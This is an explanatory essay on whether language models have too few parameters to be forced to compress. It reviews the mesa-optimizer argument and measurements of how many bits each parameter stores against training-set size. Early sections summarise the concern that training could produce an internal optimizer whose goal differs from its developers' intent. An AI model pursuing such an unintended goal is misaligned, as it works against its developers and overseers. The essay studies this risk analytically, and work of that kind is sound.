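# Are Large Neural Networks Short Enough of Parameters to Be Forced to Compress?

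## What does it mean for a network to be short of parameters, and why would it matter?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters on a large amount of text so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would improve these probabilities, then changes all the parameters slightly in those directions.

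The score is the loss, the network's average surprise at the next token. If the network assigned probability p to the correct token, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.) The loss is also a code length, as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. It is the number of bits per token a sender would need to transmit the text to a receiver who has the same network, so better predictions make the message shorter.

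A network with plenty of parameters could store its behaviour as a long list of cases, but some argue that a network with too few has to learn general procedures instead. One such procedure is to search for whatever scores best on some goal. People who work on AI safety worry about that outcome because the network's goal might differ from the one its developers intended.

### A table and a rule

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition that wraps round at 113, much as hours wrap round at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. A lookup table stores the answer for each pair. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes). The rule can be written in Python as `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters, or 72 bits of ordinary text.

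A function's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the function down in a given code. The length depends on the code, so 72 bits is enough only for a reader who already has Python. Some tables have no short description. If someone filled the 12,769 entries by rolling a 113-sided die, no rule would reproduce them, and no code could describe them in fewer than 87,000 bits on average.

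The minimum description length principle turns this into a way of choosing between models. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe its simplest form, the two-part code:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to send the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to send the data once the receiver has the model. The best model has the smallest L(M) + L(D | M). For the full set of modular sums, sending the raw answers with no model takes 0 + 87,000 bits, and sending the rule takes 72 + 0 bits.

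The number of parameters is a very poor estimate of L(M). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on this same task. Its layer sizes imply roughly 226,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up about 7.2 million bits, more than eighty times the size of the table the network replaces.

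A network can be sent in far fewer bits than it would take to send its weights directly. Sender and receiver can start from the same untrained network. The sender then transmits the data in batches, and both retrain after each batch, so the receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent any weights. Using incremental codes of this kind, Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that deep networks do compress their training data, even when the bits needed to encode the parameters are counted. So a network with many parameters can still have a short description. The safety argument depends on the separate question of whether training favours networks with short descriptions.

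### The compression argument for mesa-optimizers

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself runs a search for outputs that score well on some objective. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some tasks need a very complex policy, i.e. a very complex rule for what to do in each situation.
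2. Training methods are generally biased towards less complex solutions. Other things equal, they will favour a compressed policy.
3. A mesa-optimizer is a highly compressed policy. The weights only have to hold a way of searching, and the search then produces the details.

In chess, for example, nobody could list the right move for every position, but one strategy, searching possible continuations guided by rules of thumb, works well in all of them. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues expect a classifier trained on random noise to gain nothing from compression. Like the die-rolled table, random noise has no rule to find.

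They also describe a network that trains on a single maze. It could store the correct turn at each junction, or it could store a general method for finding paths. Suppose that each junction offers three ways on, so that storing a turn takes roughly 1.6 bits, and that a path-finding program takes roughly 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. The program is then shorter than the list of turns for any maze with more than about 1,500 junctions. For a maze that large, a training method that searched for the shortest description would produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one.

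That last step is conditional. The maze story needs a training method that really does select for short descriptions, and strongly enough to matter. The loss itself contains no such preference: a network that gets every modular sum right from a table has exactly the same loss as one that gets them right from the rule. Something else in training has to make the long description costly. Hubinger and colleagues name three candidates:

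- Limited capacity. A model's size puts a hard limit on how complex a function it can represent, so training will "squeeze out" as much performance as it can from the room available, and compact policies leave more room.
- An explicit penalty, e.g. a term in the training objective that punishes large weights, or an architecture that makes different parts of the network share weights.
- An implicit bias. Networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones even with no penalty at all.

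They were cautious about how far this applies to real training methods, where they wrote that it is "less clear" to what extent training selects mesa-optimizers. A policy can also be compressed without doing any search. The rule for modular addition, for example, involves no search and is about as compressed as a policy can be.

Only the capacity candidate needs a shortage of parameters. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains that an algorithm that takes fewer parameters would free the rest for other purposes that raise the model's score. If the spare parameters had no other good use, freeing them would not raise the score.

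### The objection that models have too many parameters

In an August 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov disputed the premise. He argued that gradient descent doesn't select for short descriptions nearly strongly enough, if at all, and that current models are "massively over-parametrized". An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. If language models are overparameterized, a shortage of parameters can't be what forces them to compress, because a network with room for the whole table doesn't need the parameters it would save by learning the rule.

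Vendrov gave no count of parameters against data to support this. In the comments on the post, he said he thinks gradient descent instead favours functions with a low norm, roughly those that small weights can produce. Having a low norm is different from having a short description. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around*, a 2019 post which argues that simplicity still matters in very large models, illustrated the difference by noting that a tall square wave is not smooth but takes only a few words to describe, while a smooth random wiggle can take pages.

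Experiments by Abudy and colleagues support Vendrov on this point, at least for very small networks. The team took networks that solve a task exactly and trained them further to see whether they would stay at the perfect solution. One task was to predict strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, and the perfect network for it has a description of 139 bits. A search by random mutation and selection, with description length as part of the score, kept the network at 139 bits. When the score penalized the squares of the weights instead, the search moved to a network of 600 bits, with a loss on test strings 11.4% above the best possible. Gradient descent with the standard penalties also moved away from the perfect solutions. The team couldn't run gradient descent with the description-length penalty because that penalty has no gradient.

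Part of the reason is that a small weight can still carry a lot of information in its later digits. The experiments used tiny recurrent networks and small samples, so they provide little evidence about how a large language model behaves. But they show that penalizing large weights can have a different effect from penalizing long descriptions.

John Wentworth replied to Vendrov two days later in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He argued that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find it. This argument for simplicity bias in large networks doesn't require a shortage of parameters. Vendrov answered in the comments that, if it were true, people should be able to distil GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 175 billion parameters) into a model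 10 to 100 times smaller. In practice, he said, distillation can shrink a model by only about a factor of two before performance collapses, so most of the parameters "really are essential".

So the same person held both that models have far more parameters than they need and that most of their parameters are essential. These claims are consistent if they are about different kinds of shortage.

### Three meanings of "short of parameters"

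People who call a model parameter-limited may mean any of the following:

- It is short of storage. The training set holds more information than the weights can store.
- It is short at the margin. Adding parameters, with all else fixed, would lower the loss.
- It is saturated. Little can go from the weights without harm to what the model does.

Calling a network "overparameterized" means that it has enough parameters for storage. Vendrov, in remarking on distillation, claims that the network is saturated. Carlsmith's point about freed parameters holds only if the network is short of parameters at the margin, meaning that it has a worthwhile use for additional ones.

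Each kind of shortage also has its own test. For storage, one compares the information in the training data with the network's capacity, meaning the most information about its data that a network of that size has been found to hold. For the margin, one trains a bigger model and compares the loss. For saturation, one removes or coarsens weights and checks how performance changes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains the intuition behind the saturation test, which is that a network that encoded its solution in a small fraction of its weights could "withstand" a lot of compression. But this test can miss slack. Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Vendrov, noted that the free directions in a network may be combinations of many parameters, in which case no single parameter can be removed.

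Some toy cases show how easily the three can be separated. All except the handwritten table assume, for illustration, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter.

A coin that lands heads 70% of the time can be modeled with one parameter, the chance of heads. Recording a million tosses takes about 880,000 bits, far more than one parameter can store. The model is therefore short of storage, but it isn't short at the margin, because adding parameters wouldn't help it predict new tosses.

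Suppose someone writes the modulo-113 table into a network by hand, one weight per answer. Everything fits, so the network is not short of storage, and the loss is zero, so it is not short at the margin either. Yet this pure lookup table is fully saturated, because deleting any weight destroys an answer.

A network with 5,000 parameters, trained on the die-rolled table, can store 18,000 bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is enough for about 2,600 of the 12,769 answers. This network is short of parameters in all three ways, and it can learn only about a fifth of the table.

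Nanda and colleagues' transformer is the opposite case. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums, about 3,800 of them, whose answers come to 26,000 bits. Its illustrative capacity is over 800,000 bits, enough to store the complete table nine times over. It first memorized its training sums, then began to get the other sums right as well after around 10,000 passes through the data. When the researchers analyzed the network, they found that it had learned an algorithm that turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations, at five different frequencies. Deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

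| Case | Short of storage? | Short at the margin? | Saturated? | What the weights hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter model of a biased coin | yes | no | yes | one probability |
| Modulo-113 table written in by hand | no | no | yes | a lookup table |
| Die-rolled table, 5,000 parameters | yes | yes | yes | part of a lookup table |
| Transformer of Nanda and colleagues | no | no | no | an algorithm |

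The bottom two rows are the awkward ones for the compression argument. One network has every kind of shortage and no algorithm, and the other has an algorithm and no shortage. (The training in that last case included a penalty on large weights, and without some such regularization the switch to the algorithm did not occur.)

### From a shortage to a particular behaviour

The die-rolled table is an extreme case because it has no rule to learn. But even when there is a rule, a shortage of parameters across the whole network doesn't determine how the network handles one particular behaviour.

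The table may take up little of a network's capacity. At the illustrative 3.6 bits per parameter, the full modulo-113 table needs about 24,000 parameters, or one seven-millionth of GPT-3's total. A model of that size could have far too few parameters to store its training text and still store this table and a great many others. Replacing the table with the rule would free at most those 24,000 parameters, so the benefit is however much they could reduce the loss if used elsewhere.

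The network can also fail to learn the behaviour. Getting a modular sum wrong adds 6.8 bits of loss each time, but if such sums almost never turn up in the text, this may well raise the total loss less than using parameters for either the table or the rule would.

A rule that is short in Python may also need many weights in a network. The transformer had to build addition out of sines and cosines, because those were what its layers could compute. Training also has to be able to find the algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path to the algorithm along which performance more or less keeps improving, and a partly built algorithm may not improve performance.

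So the argument holds for a given behaviour only if the table needs many more parameters than the algorithm, and the behaviour comes up often enough to be worth learning. How many parameters the table needs depends on how much information a single parameter can hold.

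## How many bits can one parameter store?

A perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above zero and no otherwise. Suppose a perceptron with 100 weights is given a set of random inputs, and the right answer to each is decided by a coin toss. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a setting of the weights that gets every answer right almost always exists if there are well under 200 inputs, and almost never does if there are well over 200. Each coin toss is one bit, so the perceptron can store about 200 bits, or 2 bits per weight. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1988 using methods from statistical physics.

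Theorists have no equally exact figure for the many-layered transformers in use today, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Measuring capacity with random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on pure noise. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of V = 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. A sequence of S = 64 tokens carries 704 bits, and a dataset of N sequences carries

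H = N · S · log₂ V bits.

For 4,096 sequences, that is about 2.9 million bits. As with the die-rolled table, no rule can shorten the data, so any information the network has about it must be stored in the weights.

After training, the team added up the network's surprise at every token to get the code length of the data, then subtracted that sum from H to get the amount memorized. A network that gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 has memorized nothing. The measure also counts partial knowledge. If the network gives the correct token a probability of one half, the surprise falls from 11 bits to 1, so it has memorized 10 bits of that token.

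In one check, the team gave a two-layer network of about 670,000 parameters 4,096 sequences of increasing length:

| Tokens per sequence | Information in the data | Memorized |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.44 million bits | 1.44 million bits |
| 64 | 2.88 million bits | 2.29 million bits |
| 128 | 5.77 million bits | 2.36 million bits |
| 256 | 11.5 million bits | 2.44 million bits |

The network memorized the smallest of these datasets completely. As the datasets grew eightfold from there, the amount it memorized levelled off at around 2.4 million bits, or about 3.5 bits per parameter.

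The main experiments used networks with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each network trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. Capacity rose almost linearly with the number of parameters, by about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter.

These networks stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. When the team switched to 32 bits, average capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training leaves most of the extra bits unused, at least for memorizing.

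There are two reasons for caution in applying the 3.6 figure to large language models. The largest of these networks is almost 9,000 times smaller than GPT-3, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other architectures or training methods. Also, the networks saw the data a great many times. A million steps of 2,048 sequences come to about 500,000 showings of each sequence in a set of 4,096. On the largest dataset, 8 million sequences, each one came up only about 256 times, and the network they examined stored little more than half as much as it did on smaller datasets. The team expects that more training would have closed the gap. (They also trained on real text, but there a general knowledge of the language shortens the code too, so noise gives the cleaner measure of capacity.)

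### Measuring capacity with facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts about invented people instead of noise. Each person had a name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The employer determined the city where the person worked. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, usually with new wording and a new sentence order each time.

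Most of the words in a biography are padding. "She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at" tells the reader nothing about the person, so Allen-Zhu and Li counted the network's surprise only on the names and the facts. With N people, their estimate of the knowledge in the network is

N · (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N · (log₂ S₀ − fact loss),

with both losses in bits per person. N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million. S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and log₂ S₀ is about 47.6 bits. They proved that, apart from minor terms, no model can reach those losses with fewer bits than this in its weights.

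A network that has learned a million people perfectly has zero fact loss, which gives 47.6 bits per person. Its name loss is 19.9 bits, because it can do no better than pick one of the million names at random. Since log₂ N₀ is 27.3, knowing which names exist adds another 7.3 bits per person. The total for all the people is about 55 million bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, both shallow and deep, and for many kinds of invented data. At this rate, storing the facts about the million people would take about 27 million parameters. After further training on questions about half the people, the networks could also use most of what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

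With only 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. Longer training stores 2 bits per parameter in networks of the same size, so these networks were limited by training rather than by capacity. This matters for the compression argument because a network that fails to store information that appeared rarely in training may still have plenty of unused capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never came up twice. The network still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it stored only about a twentieth as much information from them as it did without the junk. Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token barely changed the number of parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't have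 caused most of the loss. When the junk instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, there was no loss of useful information.

At 1,000 exposures, the architecture made little difference. Networks in the style of Meta's LLaMA and of Mistral stored about as much per parameter as the GPT-2 design. So did networks with no MLP layers, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately and that many researchers regard as its store of facts. Differences appeared at 100 exposures, where removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (8.8% in this case), had a capacity only 1.3 times lower per parameter, counting all its parameters.

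Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantization, which means rounding the weights to fewer possible values after training. With 8-bit weights (256 possible values), the networks kept practically all of their 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of what 8-bit weights can hold in theory. With 4-bit weights (16 possible values), capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, although 4 bits could in principle hold 2. Allen-Zhu and Li think good 4-bit models may need to be trained to work with coarse weights, rather than rounded afterward.

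Nobody has isolated why the random-token experiment gave 3.6 bits per parameter and the biographies only 2. The random-token networks were trained on the smaller datasets far more than 1,000 times, which probably explains some of the difference. The biography networks also had to learn English sentence patterns, which the count excludes, and to connect a name with its facts in any wording. The task clearly matters, since small transformers that memorized random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored only 0.785 bits per parameter.

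### Real facts, and facts that follow from other facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real data, a table of 10 million Chinese companies with details such as founding date and legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a network could learn with at least 95% accuracy. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity rose in a straight line with the number of parameters. A line fitted to networks with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. (These counts leave out the embedding table, the part of the network that turns each token into a list of numbers.)

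Capacity also rose with training time, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the networks could hardly learn any set of facts to that standard. The team estimated that learning the roughly 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact. They counted facts rather than bits, so their figures support the straight line but don't separately estimate its slope in bits per parameter.

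Their experiments with redundant facts test whether a shortage of storage leads to compression. If a network has stored the fact that Zhang is the legal representative of company A, the reverse fact, that Zhang's company is A, adds no information. They gave a 41-million-parameter network more facts than it could hold. One run trained it on the same facts in both directions. In another, the reversed facts were about different companies, so nothing was redundant. The network memorized about the same share in both runs, so the redundancy saved no space. It also saved no space on facts that it could calculate, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, but it did save space on closely related details of a single company, such as its type and the code for that type.

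So these networks were short of storage and could have freed some by using a rule, but they mostly stored the redundant facts separately. Using the rule isn't easy for a transformer, though, because it has to look up two longitudes and subtract them before it answers.

### A challenge to the straight line

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay et al., 2026) argues that earlier experiments badly underestimated capacity because of too little training and tuning. The team used facts in the form of triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The network receives the first two items as tokens and has to produce the third. The team chose a random answer for each pairing of n entities with three relations, which gave N = 3n facts. N ranged from 45 to 49,920.

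For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. The width d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. They started at a width of 32, halved it until training failed, then searched between the last width that worked and the first that failed. Each run had up to 40,000 steps to reach 100% accuracy and hold it for 50 steps in a row. Every step used the whole dataset, so the network could train on each fact up to 40,000 times, 40 times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's longest runs. An automated search tried different learning rates, schedules for lowering them, and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It ran 60 trials for each of two types of schedule, with three random starts per trial.

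The required width grew very slowly. It was 9 for 780 facts and 19 for 49,920, so 64 times as many facts took only about twice the width. The best fit was

d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Width grows with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grows exponentially with width. A statistical test rejected both a straight line and a power law. The evidence against the power law is weaker, since it also fits the data up to 6,240 facts and fails only when the larger sets are included.

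Outside the embedding table, a one-layer network of this kind with width d has 12d² + 15d parameters, or 4,617 at width 19. The 49,920 facts contain about 14 bits each, for a total of about 700,000 bits, or about 152 bits for each parameter outside the embedding table.

No parameter in these networks can hold that much. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters have room for only about 148,000 bits, roughly a fifth of the total. The rest must be in the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table has one row of d numbers per entity and grows with the data. At the largest size, it contains 99% of the network's parameters. With the table included, capacity is 0.72 bits per parameter for the smallest dataset and between 2.04 and 2.19 for every dataset of 1,560 facts or more, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

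A fixed rate of storage even predicts the logarithm. Each new entity brings three new facts, worth 3 · log₂ n bits, and one new row of d numbers. If each number stores 2.2 bits, the row has to be about

d = 3 · log₂ n / 2.2

numbers long. For 16,640 entities this gives 19.1, and the measured width was 19.0. For 4,160 entities it gives 16.4, against a measured 16.0. So the slow growth in width doesn't show that capacity outgrows the number of parameters. The width needs to grow only slowly because the number of rows is growing so fast.

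Another of their experiments helps check this. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the mix, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which made the vocabulary 48 times smaller. With less room in the table, the network needed a width of 45 instead of 6, which by the formula above takes the rest of the network from about 500 parameters to 25,000. Yet their figures work out at a similar number of bits per parameter for the whole network, about 2.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the last.

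*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a network can work. The researchers proved that a one-layer transformer can recall facts of this kind with a width that grows only with log N, if each subject's row in the embedding table contains the sum of its answers. The MLP layer then only has to pick out the answer that matches the relation. Trained networks ended up with this structure. When the researchers swapped in suitable rows for a new set of facts, the old MLP picked out the right answers without retraining. The network had learned a small reusable procedure, but the procedure relied on a full-sized table of facts. The researchers note that the total number of parameters stays about the same as when the MLP holds the facts.

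Ordinary language models don't have a table that grows like this. Their vocabulary is fixed, most names take up several tokens, and learning about one more person adds no new row. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the logarithm still appears with a table of fixed size. Their networks are also tiny, with at most about 320,000 parameters.

Their point about training is better supported. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as they say earlier teams did, the required width was much larger and grew as roughly the three-quarters power of N. They also built datasets with rules in them. In one, every relation was symmetric, like "sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one relation combined the other two, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of", so a third of the facts followed from the rest.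 Under the limited tuning, these datasets needed networks just as wide as random facts did, but under the full search they needed narrower ones at every size from 360 facts up. Whether the networks used the rules to save space therefore depended on how they were trained. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues saw so little saving from redundant facts, although their facts and networks were different.

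The architecture may also matter more than the biography experiments suggest. To store 6,240 facts, a network with the design of OLMo-3, a recent open language model, needed a width of only 6, while one with GPT-2's design needed about 14. A width of 6 implies roughly 5 bits per parameter if the OLMo-3 network uses one embedding table for both input and output, or 2.7 if it uses two.

### What theory allows

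Some proofs seem to allow far more storage per parameter than any of these experiments found. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) showed that a transformer can memorize the labels of N input sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided that different tokens are not too similar. They also proved that fewer would not be enough. By this count, a million yes-or-no labels would need only about 1,000 parameters.

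But Kajitsuka and Sato point out that their construction needs extremely precise parameters, of about √N bits each. The 1,000 parameters would need about 1,000 bits each, so the total is still a million bits. There are 2^N ways to label N inputs yes or no, so a network that can produce any of them needs at least N bits in its weights, however those bits are divided up. If the precision is fixed, the number of parameters must therefore again grow at least in proportion to N. With 16-bit parameters, a million labels need at least 62,500 parameters, and ten million need at least 625,000.

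The proof shows that suitable weights exist in a network 14 units wide and on the order of √N layers deep, but it does not show that gradient descent would find them.

Basareh and colleagues compare their result with this bound because (log N)² grows more slowly than √N, but their comparison leaves out the embedding table. With the table included, their networks grow at least as fast as the number of facts, so their result does not contradict the proven minimum.

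### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What the network stored | Exposures | Bits per weight | Parameters counted | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover, Gardner (theory) | random yes/no labels | none | unlimited | all | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | about 250 to 500,000 | 16 | all | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | about 250 to 500,000 | 32 | all | 3.83 |
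| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 | 16 | all but unused tokens | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 100 | 16 | all but unused tokens | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 | 8, rounded after training | all but unused tokens | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 | 4, rounded after training | all but unused tokens | 0.7 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 49,920 random triples | up to 40,000 | 16 (mixed precision) | all but the embedding table | 152 |
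| Basareh and colleagues | 49,920 random triples | up to 40,000 | 16 (mixed precision) | all | 2.2 |
| Kajitsuka and Sato (theory) | any labels for N sequences | none | about √N | all | about √N |

The trained networks all stored between 0.7 and 4 bits per parameter, excluding the count that omits the embedding table. These measurements are lower bounds on what the weights could hold. If a training run stores 3.6 bits per parameter, some setting of the weights holds that much, but gradient descent may have missed a better one. The estimates have already changed with more exposures and better tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports a lower bound, 2.00 bits per parameter, for one adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model.

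The only firm upper limit is the precision of the weights, and even a 16-bit network can store less than 16 bits per parameter, because many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. The measured figures are probably more relevant to the compression argument, because a network in training can't use storage that gradient descent can't reach. If those figures are too low, though, they overstate the shortage of storage. For 16-bit weights, using 3.6 bits per parameter could overstate it by a factor of 4.4 at most.

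## Do training sets hold more information than the weights can store?

To check whether a model is short of storage, one can divide the information in its training text by the capacity of its weights:

R = (D × h) / (N × c),

where D is the number of training tokens, h is the information in each token, N is the number of parameters and c is the capacity of each parameter, with h and c in bits. When R is above 1, the weights can't store everything.

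The quantity h is the hardest of these to determine, because much of any text can be predicted from general knowledge of the language and the world. A network trained on English can finish "once upon a" without having stored the page it came from, so the last word shouldn't count against its capacity. Morris and colleagues account for this with a reference model, a network of the same size or larger trained on much more text. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits to encode using the reference model's predictions and 30 bits using those of the network under study. That network has then memorized 70 bits of the passage, and could memorize at most 100. So h is the average number of bits per token needed to encode the text using a good reference model's predictions.

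For illustration, the values of R below assume that h is 2.6 bits per token and c is 3.6 bits per parameter, except where one of them varies. R is then 0.72 × D/N, and the information in the data equals the capacity of the weights at 3.6/2.6, or about 1.4, tokens per parameter.

### From GPT-3 to overtraining

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Information in the data | Capacity | R |
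|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 780 billion bits | 1,008 billion bits | 0.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 780 billion bits | 630 billion bits | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 3,640 billion bits | 252 billion bits | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 39,000 billion bits | 29 billion bits | 1,350 |

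When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, developers were using most of their extra computing power for larger models rather than for more text. GPT-3's weights could store about as much information as its training text contained. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, had slightly more capacity than it would have needed to store its training text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that this was a poor use of computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model with twice the parameters can train on only half as many tokens. The team trained more than 400 models with different splits and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla on about the same budget as Gopher, with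 a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most tests, and beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

So a lack of storage wasn't what limited Gopher. It could have stored its training text, yet it performed worse than a model that had room for only a fourteenth of its own training text.

The 20-to-1 rule counts only the compute used in training. Running a finished model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, so once it has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it saw in training, running it has used as much compute as training it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added this compute to the calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that developers who expect heavy use, around a billion requests, should train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. They also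 trained 47 models to check, and quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

Developers now overtrain small models on purpose. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost 94 times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal rule suggests. If the model used its whole capacity to store text, it could hold about 11 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of its training set.

### How much the result depends on h and c

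The number of tokens per parameter at which data and capacity are equal is c/h. The table gives it for a range of values.

| Capacity per parameter | h = 0.5 bits | h = 1 bit | h = 2.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3.6 bits | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 bits | 32 | 16 | 6.2 |

The first three capacities come from experiments, and the fourth is the absolute limit for 16-bit weights. The lowest value of h comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At four tokens for every three words, that is about half a bit per token. The rest of the information is choice of wording, which a model might be better off not storing.

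A model trained at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter has too little storage in every cell of the table except the bottom left corner, which combines the lowest h with a capacity far above any measured in experiments. The assumptions hardly matter for Llama 3 8B, because even if all 16 bits of every weight stored training data, the data would fit only if h were below 0.009 bits per token.

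It is unclear, however, whether GPT-3 was short of storage, because small changes in the assumptions can move its R from above 1 to below it. R is exactly 1 if h is 2.1 bits instead of 2.6, and 2.2 if c is 2 bits. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens also include repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that training went through Wikipedia about three times but used less than half of the largest collection of web pages. Counting repeated text only once leaves roughly 240 billion tokens, which puts R just below 1.

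R overstates the shortage in other models too, because developers usually report all the tokens a model processed, including repeats. But Llama 3 8B would have to have been trained on its average passage 1,350 times for the distinct text to fit in its weights. R also understates the shortage in one respect, because it does not count the general knowledge that the reference model supplies, whereas the model under study has to store its own general knowledge in the same weights.

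Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Its 12.5 trillion training tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers the developers compared it with. Comparisons of tokens per parameter between models are therefore accurate to within perhaps 20%. The text contains the same amount of information under either tokenizer, so each token carries more when there are fewer of them, and an h of 2.6 bits under another tokenizer would become at least 3.1 under this one.

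### Recent open-weight models

Most of the largest models with publicly downloadable weights are now mixture-of-experts networks. Their storage capacity depends more on their total parameters than on the parameters active for each token, since the mixture-of-experts network that Allen-Zhu and Li tested lost little capacity per parameter.

The table below covers models from five developers, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). R is based on total parameters.

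| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 | 11 |
| *A.X K1* | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 19 | 300 | 14 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 | 15 |
| *GLM-5* | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 | 28 |
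| *Arcee Trinity*, Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 | 31 |
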